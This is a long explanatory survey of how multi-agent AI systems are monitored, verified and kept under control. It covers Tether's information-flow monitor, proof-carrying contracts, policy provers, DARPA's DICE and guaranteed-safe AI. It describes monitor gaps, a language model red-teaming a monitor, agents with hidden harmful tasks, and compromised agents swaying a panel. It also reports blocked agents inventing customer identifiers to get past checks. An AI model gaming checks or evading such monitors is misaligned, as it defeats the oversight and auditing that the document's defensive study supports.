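Schneider proved in 2000 that a monitor that can only halt a run can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor has to decide from what has happened so far, so if it halts one run at some point, it would also halt every other run with the same beginning. Every run it forbids therefore has a finite beginning that no continuation can make acceptable, which is what defines a safety property. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, accept that their own monitor is limited to safety properties.

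A halting monitor can therefore block a payment that lacks three scores above 0.5, but it can't make the panel reach a decision. It also can't enforce some safety properties, such as a one-hour deadline for decisions, because halting the panel after 59 minutes doesn't produce a decision.

A monitor that can also edit a run, by holding back, replacing or inserting actions, can enforce more. It could meet the deadline by entering a refusal after 59 minutes. It could also enforce the rule that every payment eventually gets an entry in the shop's accounts. This isn't a safety property, because a payment without an entry may still get one later. The monitor can hold each payment until its entry appears and then release it, as long as the accounts program will write the entry before the money moves. An edit can still be a bad decision, though. For example, the refusal after 59 minutes may go to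 an honest customer.

It is harder for the monitor to establish whether agent A swayed the panel, because checking noninterference requires comparing runs and the monitor has only one. The monitor can still guarantee noninterference by blocking more than it needs to, for example by dropping every message from A to B. But this can also block messages that would have changed nothing, so the monitor can't enforce noninterference exactly.

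A monitor can limit the size of the influence. Suppose every agent submits its first score before it receives any messages, and the monitor adjusts any later score that differs from the first by more than 0.1 so that it differs by exactly 0.1. B's final score then stays within 0.1 of a first score that A could not affect, so B's final scores after two different messages from A can differ by at most 0.2. The monitor enforces only a safety property of a single run. The bound across runs also depends on agents submitting their first scores before any messages arrive.

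Each night, the shop could also rerun 200 of the day's requests with a neutral message in place of A's. In about ten days it would have the 1,900 pairs it needs to measure A's effect on the panel to within two percentage points. This could show that A has begun to sway the panel in general, but not whether A swayed it on a particular request.

A monitor can also miss violations if its record is too short. If a fraudster tries to get a card number out of the panel over four conversations, a monitor that starts each conversation with a blank record can't detect the pattern. A monitor that counts the digits each customer has received across all conversations can block the last four digits. With the longer record, a rule about four separate runs becomes a safety property of one long run.

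### Tether's proofs and tests

Tether guards agents that run commands on a computer, such as coding agents. The text of a command doesn't reliably show what it will do, so Tether first runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds any network request at a gateway. It records the command's calls to the operating system and translates them into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying or uploading a file. A policy engine checks these actions, and Tether makes the command's changes permanent only if the engine allows the actions.

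The engine relies on information-flow labels. Each file *r* has a label σ(*r*), and the agent has a label *T* for the data it has read so far. When the agent reads *r*, *T* becomes *T* ⊔ σ(*r*), the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. In one example, an agent is allowed to upload a public report but not the company's inventory. It uploads the report, overwrites it with the inventory and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload but blocks the second, because the copy gave the report file the inventory's label.

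Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy engine in Lean, so their theorems apply to the code that runs. They proved that adding a permissive rule can't override a denial, that the order of the rules doesn't matter and that a blocked action leaves the labels unchanged. They also proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy from their tests, including that data marked secret never leaves the local network and never reaches an agent that starts with none. These results hold for action sequences of any length.

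However, the theorems cover only the 11 kinds of action. Nobody has proved that Tether translates the operating system's calls correctly, and if it missed a copy, a sensitive file could keep a public label. To test the translation, Sistla and colleagues generated file operations whose correct labels they knew, carried them out with randomly chosen commands and compared the results. They also had a language model try to get past the monitor in ten tasks, with up to 15 rounds each. The model's success rate fell from 40 per cent to zero over three versions, as they fixed the gaps it revealed. Even if all 150 rounds had been independent, zero successes would be consistent with a true rate of up to 2 per cent.

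They then replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. In some runs the agent was honest, and in others it had a hidden harmful task. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a monitor for the coding tool Claude Code in which a language model judges each command.

| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Honest runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode with its default rules | 315 of 344 | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
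| Auto Mode with Tether's policy in its instructions | 307 of 344 | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

The comparison favours Tether, because it includes only runs whose every action Tether can trace and model. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28 per cent of runs in one benchmark and 22 per cent in the other can be judged only by reading their content, for instance when an agent writes harmful code into a file it is allowed to edit. Detecting a persuasive lie in a permitted message to another refund agent would also require reading the message. Sistla and colleagues refined the policy on runs from the benchmarks until it stopped blocking too many honest runs, so the false-alarm rate may be higher elsewhere.

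False alarms are the main drawback they measured. At a false-alarm rate of 4.7 per cent, a monitor on the refund panel would block about 94 of 2,000 honest requests a day. If there were also five attacks that day and the monitor caught them all, only about one block in twenty would be correct, and staff might soon approve blocked requests without checking them. Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected files, which an owner might want to know about anyway. Sistla and colleagues report no running times, but they say the tracing tool slowed their experiments.

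### Checking messages and demanding proofs

A much lighter monitor checks only the messages between agents. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) wrote the rules of classical bargaining and auctions as constraints on messages. Their software checks each message against these constraints, and repairs it if necessary, before the other agent receives it. They chose this method over model checking because it is practical in a live system, although it proves nothing about the negotiation as a whole.

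Each condition had 30 trials with each of two language models. The check made the outcomes less variable with both. Every negotiation under fixed bargaining rules ended in agreement, but so did about 97 per cent of free conversations with one model and 93 per cent with the other. The improvement is one or two negotiations out of 30, which could easily be chance.

In their auction experiment, a classical theorem about this type of auction shows that no bidder can do better than to bid exactly what the item is worth to it, but a language model may still bid something else. One model bid its exact value in every trial. The other came close but bid its exact value in only 3.3 per cent of trials. A message check can't detect this, because a bid of £90 looks the same whether the item is worth £90 or £95 to the bidder.

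Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, demand more from the agent. Before an agent can book, pay or send anything, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action keeps to a contract. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct. In their example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. At every moment, the state *x* of the task must satisfy

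spent(*x*) ≤ €2,000, and recipients(*x*) ⊆ {consulate}, and rating(*h*) ≥ 7 for every booked hotel *h*,

where the recipients are those who have received the passport. The agency's agent first tries to book a hotel that pays it a commission. It can't prove that the hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7, so nothing happens. It then asks for a rating, which comes back as 5, and asking again returns the same number. Later it books a hotel with a rating of 8 for €900. That leaves at most €1,100 for the other two nights, but the contract sets no limit on each booking, so the agent can divide the money as it likes.

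An ordinary monitor checks whether each action is allowed, so someone must work out in advance which actions are safe. Here the agent must prove that each action is allowed, and checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions hold throughout the task for every possible agent, including a malicious one. The theorem assumes that the Airlock's software is sound and that its descriptions of the tools are accurate. If the description of the booking tool left out a fee, the agent could prove that it was within budget while the family paid more than €2,000. Questions that no formula can settle go to an "expert" fixed when the contract is signed, such as a particular language model with a particular prompt. The expert's verdict counts as true even if it is wrong.

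Ciliberto and colleagues develop the method for one agent under one contract. The shop's owner could still use it by treating the whole refund panel as a single agent. A contract that caps the day's refunds at £5,000 would then hold even if A had persuaded all four others. But the owner couldn't add the condition that A has persuaded nobody, because that isn't a fact about the state of the task at any one moment.

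### What a change in permissions adds

Agents often need a permission that their designer didn't foresee. When OpenShell denies a network request, the agent can propose a new rule and wait for a decision. NVIDIA's policy prover helps with the review by comparing the permissions before and after the change. In effect, a solver looks for a request *q* such that

new(*q*) ∧ ¬old(*q*),

meaning that the new rules allow it and the old ones don't. If no such request exists, the change adds no permission that the model covers.

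A design proposal for OpenShell says the prover should report any change that newly allows a program to do one of four things: reach internal addresses that can hold cloud credentials, use credentials at a new destination, send a new type of request to a destination where it already had credentials, or use credentials over a connection whose contents OpenShell can't inspect. For example, the prover might report that the program curl can now send PUT requests, which can change data, to GitHub. It gives no severity score, because the same permission can be routine in one job and alarming in another. It also ignores the agent's explanation, which a compromised agent could make sound harmless.

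If the prover reports no new findings for a policy change, the change could in principle skip human review. zredlined (2026), an OpenShell contributor, describes a version that approves such changes in about a second and sends the rest to a reviewer. The proposal would allow automatic approval only where the owner has opted in. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes a stricter process, in which a developer approves or rejects every request. According to notes on OpenShell, the prover withholds approval for the parts of a policy that it doesn't yet model.

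Other companies also use proofs to compare rules in this way. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has a tool that reports whether a new set of access rules allows the same requests as the old set or additional ones. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) gives the example of a rule that opens two network ports in production. While tidying the rule, an agent drops a pair of brackets, which would open one of the ports everywhere. A test that tried only production systems would miss the mistake, but an attempt to prove the two rules equivalent would fail immediately.

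These tools compare what agents may access, which reveals little about how they influence one another. If the owner let refund agents attach a paragraph to each score, a prover that tracks network destinations and credentials would report nothing. Permissions can also combine. If A can read card numbers and F can send email, neither can leak a card number alone, but together they can if A may write to F. zredlined's *OpenShell Policy Prover (OPP) roadmap* lists reasoning about several agents as a later expansion.

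### Changes that need no new check

An agent may also change its own behaviour after launch. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, Gordon asks which kinds of learning preserve a property that someone has already verified. Each agent follows a plan with a finite number of states, the actions it may take in each and the conditions for moving between them. One example has a lander on another planet and two rovers. The far rover F collects samples and passes them to the intermediate rover I, which takes them to the lander L. A model checker verified two properties:

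□¬(I delivers ∧ L transmits) and □(F delivers → ◊ L receives).

The first forbids a delivery while the lander is sending data to Earth. The second requires that whenever F delivers something, the lander eventually receives something.

Suppose the lander's transmitter breaks and the lander deletes "transmit" from its plan. Gordon shows that nobody needs to repeat the check, because both properties must hold in every run that the plans allow, and the deletion only removes runs. The argument covers only runs that never end, so an engineer should also make sure that the deletion doesn't leave an agent with nothing to do.

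Gordon gives counterexamples showing that other changes can break a verified property. If the lander learned to transmit in a state where it used to receive, agent I might deliver at the wrong moment. Gordon offers algorithms that recheck only what the change could have affected. The largest measured speed-up over a full check was about half a billion times, enough to reduce 16 years of computing to one second. Speed matters because the agents must recheck while they are working.

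A monitor could enforce a ban on transmitting, and this would need no new proof. But as Gordon points out, nobody would then have shown that the plan still does its job without that action. A local change can also disrupt a larger system. The paper gives an example from 1991, when AT&T tried to relieve an electricity shortage in New York by connecting its own generators to the local grid. The resulting overload cut off AT&T's power, its regional network failed, and the failure spread until it stopped air travel across the United States.

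Gordon's distinction applies well to the software around a language model. Removing a tool from agent B only takes away actions, while adding one allows new runs that nobody has checked. The distinction doesn't apply to retraining the model, because nobody can tell from billions of changed weights whether the update only removed behaviour. It also doesn't cover every property that compares runs, because removing behaviour can break some of them.

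### New models, more agents and longer memories

A theorem doesn't expire, but a change can take the panel outside its assumptions.

| Change to the refund panel | Design theorems that still apply | Checks to repeat | Test results that lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version of B's model | Those that allow any program in B's place, such as the trimming theorem | Any that assumed something about B's answers | All results for panels that include B |
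| Two more agents | Trimming, if the number of compromised agents stays within its limit | The search of all states, and the proof that messages can't deadlock | All results for the panel as a whole |
| Memory between requests | Trimming, but only from the scores with which each request starts | Any search that started every request afresh | All trials that started with empty memories |

The first row is the most favourable to design guarantees. The trimming theorem does not depend on B behaving well, and neither does a model-checking search that let B give any answer the software accepts, so both results still hold. Monitors and proof-carrying contracts keep working for the same reason. The theorem about SecMAS, the rule that selects the answer most like its neighbours, still applies only after someone re-measures how close the new model's answers are to the correct ones.

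When one agent's model changes, the owner has to measure its influence again from scratch. Two Claude models with the same version number behaved very differently in Wang's audit tests, so a similar name doesn't justify keeping an old result. The other four agents also have to be measured again, because influence depends on both the sender and the receiver. If five agents run on five different models and each model changes four times a year, the panel changes every 18 days on average. Repeating the 300 trials after each change takes 6,000 trials a year, as many requests as the shop handles in three days. The owner should also check that an upgrade hasn't put several agents on the same model, which would undermine the reason for expecting only one to be compromised.

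The trimming theorem still holds when agents are added, but its assumption that at most one agent is compromised becomes less likely to be true. Suppose each agent independently has a 2 per cent chance of being compromised. The chance that two or more are compromised is about 0.4 per cent on a panel of five and 0.8 per cent on a panel of seven. If the larger panel trims two scores on each side instead of one, defeating it takes at least three compromised agents, which has a chance of about 0.03 per cent. So the extra agents reduce the risk only if the owner also changes the trimming rule.

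When agents join the panel, a search of all states has to start again. The panel of five had about 29 million combinations of first and current scores, and a panel of seven has about 27.5 billion, so a search that took three minutes would now take two days. Deriving each agent's program from one global description handles this growth better, because the designer can add the new agents to the description and derive the programs again under the same theorem.

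Memory can weaken the guarantee even if no one edits the software. When agents carry over only their scores, the trimming theorem still rules out the drift that anchoring allows. But if they also remember what the others argued last week, A may have affected B's first score before the exchange begins. The theorem then protects a starting point that B did not reach independently.

The monitor's record has to last as long as the agents' memories. If B keeps its notes overnight but the monitor clears B's label, the monitor will treat notes B made from yesterday's sensitive data as public. However, no action in Tether lowers an agent's label, so an agent that never forgets can only become more restricted as it works.

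Tests of agents with memory have to cover whole series of requests. If agent A can build trust over 50 requests and then misuse it, 300 requests in a row amount to only six such series, and those six are not independent. To show that no more than 1 per cent of series fail, the tester needs 300 separate series, or 15,000 requests. The owner can avoid having to test whole series by clearing every agent's memory after each request and keeping lasting facts, such as a customer's past refunds, in a database that the agents can read but not write to.

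## Combining the evidence and judging the claim

The shop's owner now has a theorem about trimming scores, proofs about software, test results and a monitor's log. Assume-guarantee reasoning can join this evidence into one argument. An engineer writes a contract for each part of the system, stating what the part assumes and what it guarantees if the assumption holds. When one part guarantees what another assumes, nobody has to take that assumption on trust.

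| Part of the refund panel | Assumes | Guarantees | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message protocol | The agents share no files or memory outside it | Each first score is the one the agent would give alone | A theorem about the order of messages, and an inspection of the running system |
| Trimming program | Each first score is the one the agent would give alone, and at most one agent is compromised | If four agents would each refuse alone, the median stays at or below 0.5 | A theorem about the rule, and a proof about the code |
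| Payment monitor | The payment service takes orders only from the monitor | The shop pays only if the median exceeds 0.5 | Verification of the monitor, and a check of who can reach the payment service |

Together, these contracts establish the owner's promise that the shop will not pay a refund that four of the agents would each refuse on their own. This assumes that the agents cannot communicate outside the protocol, that at most one of them is compromised, and that the payment service acts only on the monitor's instructions. The owner can replace any part without redoing the argument for the others, provided the new part meets the same contract.

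Circular contracts, in which each agent's guarantee depends on the other's, need care. Suppose agent A guarantees a score of at most 0.5 as long as B's score is at most 0.5, and B guarantees the same. If both send 1, neither has broken its contract, because neither assumption held. Combining the contracts proves that both scores stay at or below 0.5 only if both start there and each agent's next score stays there whenever the other's current score does. Dantas and colleagues list contracts between agents as a direction for research, so a supplier who relies on such contracts should expect detailed questions.

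### Three layers and their arithmetic

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, build a whole safety architecture from such contracts. Their example is a care-home robot that plans with a language model. A caregiver asks it to visit three rooms before 15:00, check on the residents and bring water if they need it. The plan then has to pass three layers of checks:

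- The user layer compares the plan with the request, the rules and ethical limits before the robot observes anything. It would reject a route through a bathroom with the cameras on.
- The operational layer checks whether the robot's certification covers the current conditions. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor.
- The functional layer controls the robot's movements from moment to moment. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

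Each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption, and each holds only with some probability. Call these probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃. The simplest way to combine them is to add up the chances of failure, which gives

P(all three hold) ≥ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2.

With the paper's illustrative values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the chances of failure add up to 23 per cent, so the system is safe at least 77 per cent of the time. This limit holds however the failures are related. The chain rule of probability gives an exact figure but needs more information:

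P(all three hold) = *p*₁ × P(layer 2 holds, given layer 1) × P(layer 3 holds, given layers 1 and 2).

If the first layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later, the second and third factors may be higher than 0.90 and 0.92. Bensalem and colleagues suppose they are 0.94 and 0.96, which gives 85.7 per cent. Multiplying the original three values, which assumes the layers fail independently, gives 78.7 per cent.

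Another of their formulas is wrong. It starts from the 77 per cent and adds the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together. With 2 per cent for each of the three pairs, it gives a lower limit of 83 per cent. But their exact calculation from the same figures, with a 0.4 per cent chance that all three layers fail together, gives 82.6 per cent, and a lower limit can't exceed the true value. The error comes from counting a run in which all three layers fail as safe. Adding only the two largest overlaps gives a valid limit of 81 per cent. The 85.7 per cent is also inconsistent with these overlaps, because if the first two layers fail together 2 per cent of the time, the second factor in the chain rule is about 0.916, not 0.94. The numbers are only illustrations, but a reviewer who finds such arithmetic in a supplier's safety case should redo it.

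Measuring the real values is harder than combining them. Each step an agent takes depends on earlier ones, and the same instruction can produce different plans, so statistics for independent trials don't directly apply. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge this and call their formulas "a principled certification target rather than deployable certificates".

### Are the layers required?

The title claims that this structure is necessary, and the argument depends on when information becomes available. Bensalem and colleagues require the check on intent to use only what is known before any observation, the check on conditions to wait for sensor data, and the check on movement to happen during the movement. They conclude that any design with fewer than three separately certified stages either violates one of these requirements or recreates the three stages inside a single component.

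The demands already describe three stages, so the conclusion adds little to them. A single program could first read the sensors, then check both the caregiver's authority and the conditions, and only then let the robot move. The robot would never carry out an unauthorised plan, but the program would break the first demand because it checks intent after making an observation. Bensalem and colleagues justify that demand by pointing out that physical actions are often irreversible, which is a reason to check before acting but not before observing. They could reply that a robot often has to move to observe. That is fair for a robot on its way to Room 15, but it doesn't apply to the refund panel, which can read the whole order file before it pays. The clause about rebuilding the stages also makes the claim very hard to refute, because any single program that did the job would count as having three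 layers.

The evidence still supports the weaker claim that separate layers make it easier for an outsider to measure and audit each factor in the chain rule, which is a good reason to prefer them. But a single program could also log the result of each check, and the chain rule would apply to that log just as well.

The architecture covers only one agent, as Bensalem and colleagues say. Other agents' messages can lead an agent to a false belief even when no single message looks malicious. Bensalem and colleagues suggest adding a layer that traces every instruction back to a verified person. On the refund panel, such a layer could confirm that a message came from agent A, but it couldn't check whether A had chosen its facts fairly.

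### When failures coincide

When every layer has to hold for a system to be safe, it helps if the layers fail on the same occasions. If the failures of the robot's three layers overlapped as much as possible, the system would be safe 90 per cent of the time instead of 77. But coinciding failures are harmful in the refund panel, because the trimming theorem's guarantee holds only if no more than one agent is compromised.

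Suppose each agent has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised on any request, independently of the others. The chance that two or more of the five are compromised is

1 − 0.99⁵ − 5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that all five agents run on the same model, and that 1 per cent of requests contain a document that fools this model. Each agent still has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised, but whenever one is, all five are. The chance of two or more is therefore 1 per cent, ten times higher. At 2,000 requests a day, about 20 would fall outside the guarantee instead of two. The shop could pay all 20.

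If even a tenth of each agent's 1 per cent chance of being fooled comes from documents that fool every agent, the chance that two or more are fooled rises to about 0.18 per cent, nearly double the figure for independent agents.

The evidence needed differs from one number to the next:

| Number | Evidence that bears on it | Evidence that doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| At most one compromised agent, in the theorem | The proof of the trimming rule | Any number of tests |
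| 1% for each agent | Attacks on that agent with forged documents and misleading messages | Clean trials on ordinary requests |
| 0.1% for two or more, if independent | Tests that give all five agents the same documents and count how many fail together | Separate tests of each agent |
| 1% for two or more, if one document fools all | A record of which model fills each seat, and tests of whether an attack on one model works on another | The trimming theorem |

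Confirming the 0.1 per cent directly would take about 3,000 clean joint trials, by the rule for clean trials. A quicker test is to collect 30 documents that fool agent A and show them to the other four agents. Only about one of the 30 should fool any other agent if the agents fail independently, whereas all 30 will if they share the weakness. The result will probably lie in between even when the models differ, because a forgery good enough to fool one model is more likely to fool another. Bensalem and colleagues make a similar point about using different language models in different layers, since leading models share much of their training data.

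The owner can also choose which model runs each agent to suit the rule. Suppose two agents run on one model, two on a second and one on a third, and the rule discards the two highest and two lowest scores. A document that causes one model to fail then compromises at most two agents, which the rule tolerates. The guarantee lapses only if at least two models fail on the same request. If each model fails on 1 per cent of requests, independently of the others, that happens on about 0.03 per cent of requests. The drawback is that the agents learn less from each other's scores.

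The total must also include the chance that the panel's other assumptions fail. Suppose inspection and testing put the chance of a hidden channel between the agents at no more than 0.1 per cent per request, and the chance of a payment that bypasses the monitor at no more than 0.01 per cent. Adding the chances of failure gives a total of at most about 0.21 per cent if the agents are independent and 1.11 per cent if they share a weakness. In the second case, more work on the monitor would barely change the result. Combining limits also lowers the owner's confidence. If each of three limits holds with 95 per cent confidence, the owner can be only 85 per cent confident that all three hold, unless the tests are known to be independent.

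### DICE and tests with 100,000 agents

A large research programme is about to rely on this kind of reasoning. DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026) is a funding call from the US military's research agency for groups of AI agents that organise themselves without a central controller. The groups are meant to keep working when some agents fail, fall under an attacker's control or develop goals of their own. Submissions closed in August 2026 and the budget assumes a February 2027 start, so there are no results yet.

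DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE) Questions and Answers (Q&As)* states that the programme expects "stochastic convergence with statistical guarantees, not strict determinism". The group of agents should stay within certain bounds, but the same starting conditions need not lead to the same behaviour every time.

Each team has to build software that coordinates the agents and software that keeps each agent in its assigned role. How far ahead the coordination software can plan depends on how long the role software can guarantee that an agent will stay in its role. This is assume-guarantee reasoning with a statistical guarantee. If each of 100,000 agents had a 99.9 per cent chance of staying in its role for the whole planning period, about 100 would still drift out of it. The coordination software would have to tolerate those 100, even if they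 all drifted for the same reason.

DARPA will judge the teams in simulations that grow over three phases:

| Phase | Main concern | Agents | Messages in a mission | Messages allowed for replanning among *n* agents grow as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (9 months) | Doing better than central control | 500 | 5,000 | *n*² |
| 2 (15 months) | Resisting attack | 5,000 | 50,000 | *n* log *n* |
| 3 (12 months) | Scale | 100,000 | 1 million | *n* |

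In the second and third phases, the teams also compete against each other. Each agent has to stay in its role under attack for 1,000 reasoning steps in the second phase and 10,000 in the third.

Such tests could confirm that a method copes with the simulated missions at these sizes, and show which of two methods recovers faster after losing the same agents. They could also refute a claim. If a team says its method tolerates 100 rogue agents and the group collapses with 50, the claim is false as stated.

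The tests can't establish how often agents will be compromised in use. DARPA says that the testers will simulate a compromised agent by instructing an agent to act like one, so the testers choose how many agents are compromised and whether these share a model or a location. On the refund panel, compromising one agent on purpose could show whether trimming works, but not whether the chance of two compromised agents is 0.1 or 1 per cent. An instructed agent may also be a poor attacker. In the persuasion tests by Smith and colleagues, one model refused 95 per cent of the time when told to coerce another agent.

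A run with 100,000 interacting agents counts as one trial, not 100,000, because a single false message may affect all of them. After thirty runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent per run. The simulations need not model detailed physics, and experiments on physical platforms are out of scope, so applying the results to real drones would require separate evidence.

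### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Some researchers want more than test statistics. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues call for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, based on a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that connects the two. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis for an ARIA programme, applies a related idea to software, hardware and control systems. One kind of specification it describes is an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

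Supporters claim that such guarantees are attainable and that society needs them. For the first claim, Ammann points to HACMS, an earlier US military research programme whose verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. AI has since reduced the effort such proofs take. For systems that contain neural networks, AI can also search for a certificate, a compact mathematical object that implies the desired property and is much easier to check than to find. For the second claim, Ammann argues that AI already produces software faster than people can check it. Without better checking, there will be preventable security failures and useful applications that nobody trusts enough to adopt.

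The critics' central objection long predates language models. Ciliberto and colleagues trace it to Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985): a proof relates a system to a model but never relates the model to the world. Winikoff's rubbish-clearing robot is a small example, because the proof covered the robot's map and not the actual rubbish on the floor. The objection also applies to probabilistic proofs. A proved limit of one harmful outcome in a million holds only for the model, so it can be badly wrong in practice if the model omits a common kind of fraud.

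Ciliberto and colleagues reply by turning the gap into two explicit assumptions. Fidelity means that the system's records remain a valid description of the world. Adequacy means that, whenever such records satisfy the contract, the world is safe:

ρ(*w*, *s*) ∧ C(*s*) ⇒ Safe(*w*).

Here ρ(*w*, *s*) means the records *s* validly describe the world *w*, and C(*s*) means the records satisfy the contract. Suppose the refund panel's contract caps the day's recorded refunds at £5,000, and "safe" means that no more than £5,000 leaves the shop in refunds. The records validly describe the world if the money that has left is no more than the recorded total. Adequacy then follows by arithmetic. The shop's procedures have to ensure fidelity, which fails if staff issue unrecorded refunds by phone. By their theorem, the world stays safe whatever the agent does if these two assumptions and several about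 the software hold.

A critic can correctly object that *w* is still a mathematical object, so the theorem connects one model to a larger one. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that people must still decide whether "Safe" expresses what they want. In the example, "Safe" doesn't cover whether the customers deserved their refunds. But the reply still leaves the owner with a short list of assumptions, each of which someone can investigate and take responsibility for. Ammann similarly writes that as proofs scale up "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions, as well as monitors that check whether new observations still fit the model.

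The critics are right about the limit of proof, but testing has the same limit. A simulation shows how a system behaves in simulated surroundings, and someone has to argue that these resemble the real ones. The objection therefore counts more against the word "guaranteed" than in favour of tests. Whether a quantified guarantee is attainable depends on the property. A guaranteed cap on payments is attainable now, because a few records describe everything that matters, but a guarantee that the agents do no harm is not, because nobody has a model of the world that covers all the harm they might do.

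The claim that society needs such guarantees is harder to assess. ARIA's programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann now thinks timely international agreement is less likely, and the programme has shifted towards making society more resilient. It also moved £18 million from training AI models to building verification tools. These changes reflect politics and the speed of AI progress, and don't show that the guarantees are unnecessary.

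### How strong the published evidence is

In their survey, Dantas and colleagues rated the evidence for nine of the main claims in research on specifying, verifying and enforcing agents' behaviour. They adapted GRADE, a scale from medicine that runs from High through Moderate and Low to Very Low. They rated the evidence Moderate for two claims and Very Low for the other seven.

The two claims rated Moderate are that none of 16 agents scored above 60 per cent on a broad safety benchmark, and that language models produce well-formed temporal logic more than 90 per cent of the time. Neither is evidence that any method of assurance works. The claims rated Very Low include several that a supplier might want to quote, such as 100 per cent compliance with runtime rules in closed domains. A Very Low rating means the reported figure is likely to differ substantially from what larger studies would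 find, usually because it comes from one or two studies in a narrow setting. A claim with this rating could still be true.

The ratings may be too high. Dantas and colleagues started every claim at High, although the medical guidelines start observational studies at Low. They say that readers who prefer the stricter rule should lower each rating by a level, which would leave no claim above Low. A single reviewer chose the 38 studies, and a later check found 11 relevant studies missing from the survey. Only two of the 38 verify multi-agent systems, and both treat the group as a single sequence of steps. The survey therefore provides very little evidence about social influence between agents.

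Dantas and colleagues' main warning applies to any certificate. A model checker that works from a mistranslated specification can report "no violation found" for an unsafe plan. They see the specification as the weak point, so a more powerful checker wouldn't help.

They also warn against judging safety by the number of blocked actions. In one study of agents that handle customers' transactions, a monitor stopped up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents invented customer identifiers to get past the checks. This result is rated Very Low because it comes from one study with two models. It still suggests that if the refund panel's monitor requires a receipt number, it should look the number up in the order file, because an agent might make one up.

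### Questions for a "guaranteed by design" claim

Suppose a supplier offers the shop a refund panel and promises that one compromised agent can't get a refund approved if the other four would refuse it. A reviewer could ask the following questions.

| Question | A good answer for the refund panel |
|---|---|
| What exactly can't happen? | The shop can't pay a refund that four of the five agents would each refuse on their own. The promise doesn't cover a request that fools several agents. |
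| Which systems does the theorem cover, and is this one of them? | It covers five-agent panels in which ordinary code trims one score on each side and takes the median. A proof about the code shows that this panel is one of them. |
| How many agents may be compromised, and why no more? | One. The supplier lists the model in each seat and shows what happened when all five agents read the same forged documents. |
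| Which numbers come from measurement, and on what inputs? | The 1% for each agent comes from attackers who revised their forgeries after each failure. A rate from ordinary requests would be too optimistic. |
| What must be true of the world, and who answers for it? | Documents in the order file must be genuine. A named person runs the checks on customers' uploads. |
| What would refute the promise, and who would notice? | A log with four sound agents' first scores at or below 0.5, followed by a payment. The log wouldn't reveal a private channel between agents, so someone inspects for one separately. |
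| Which changes end the guarantee? | A new model in any seat requires new joint tests. Adding agents or letting them remember past requests requires a new look at the assumptions. |
| What does the guarantee cost? | A panel that refused every request would keep the promise. The supplier reports how many honest customers it refuses, including those whose receipt only one agent noticed. |

The third question deserves the most time, because the supplier may have an excellent proof of the trimming rule and still have no evidence that the agents fail independently. In that case, the reviewer should assume that whatever fools one agent fools them all, and use 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.
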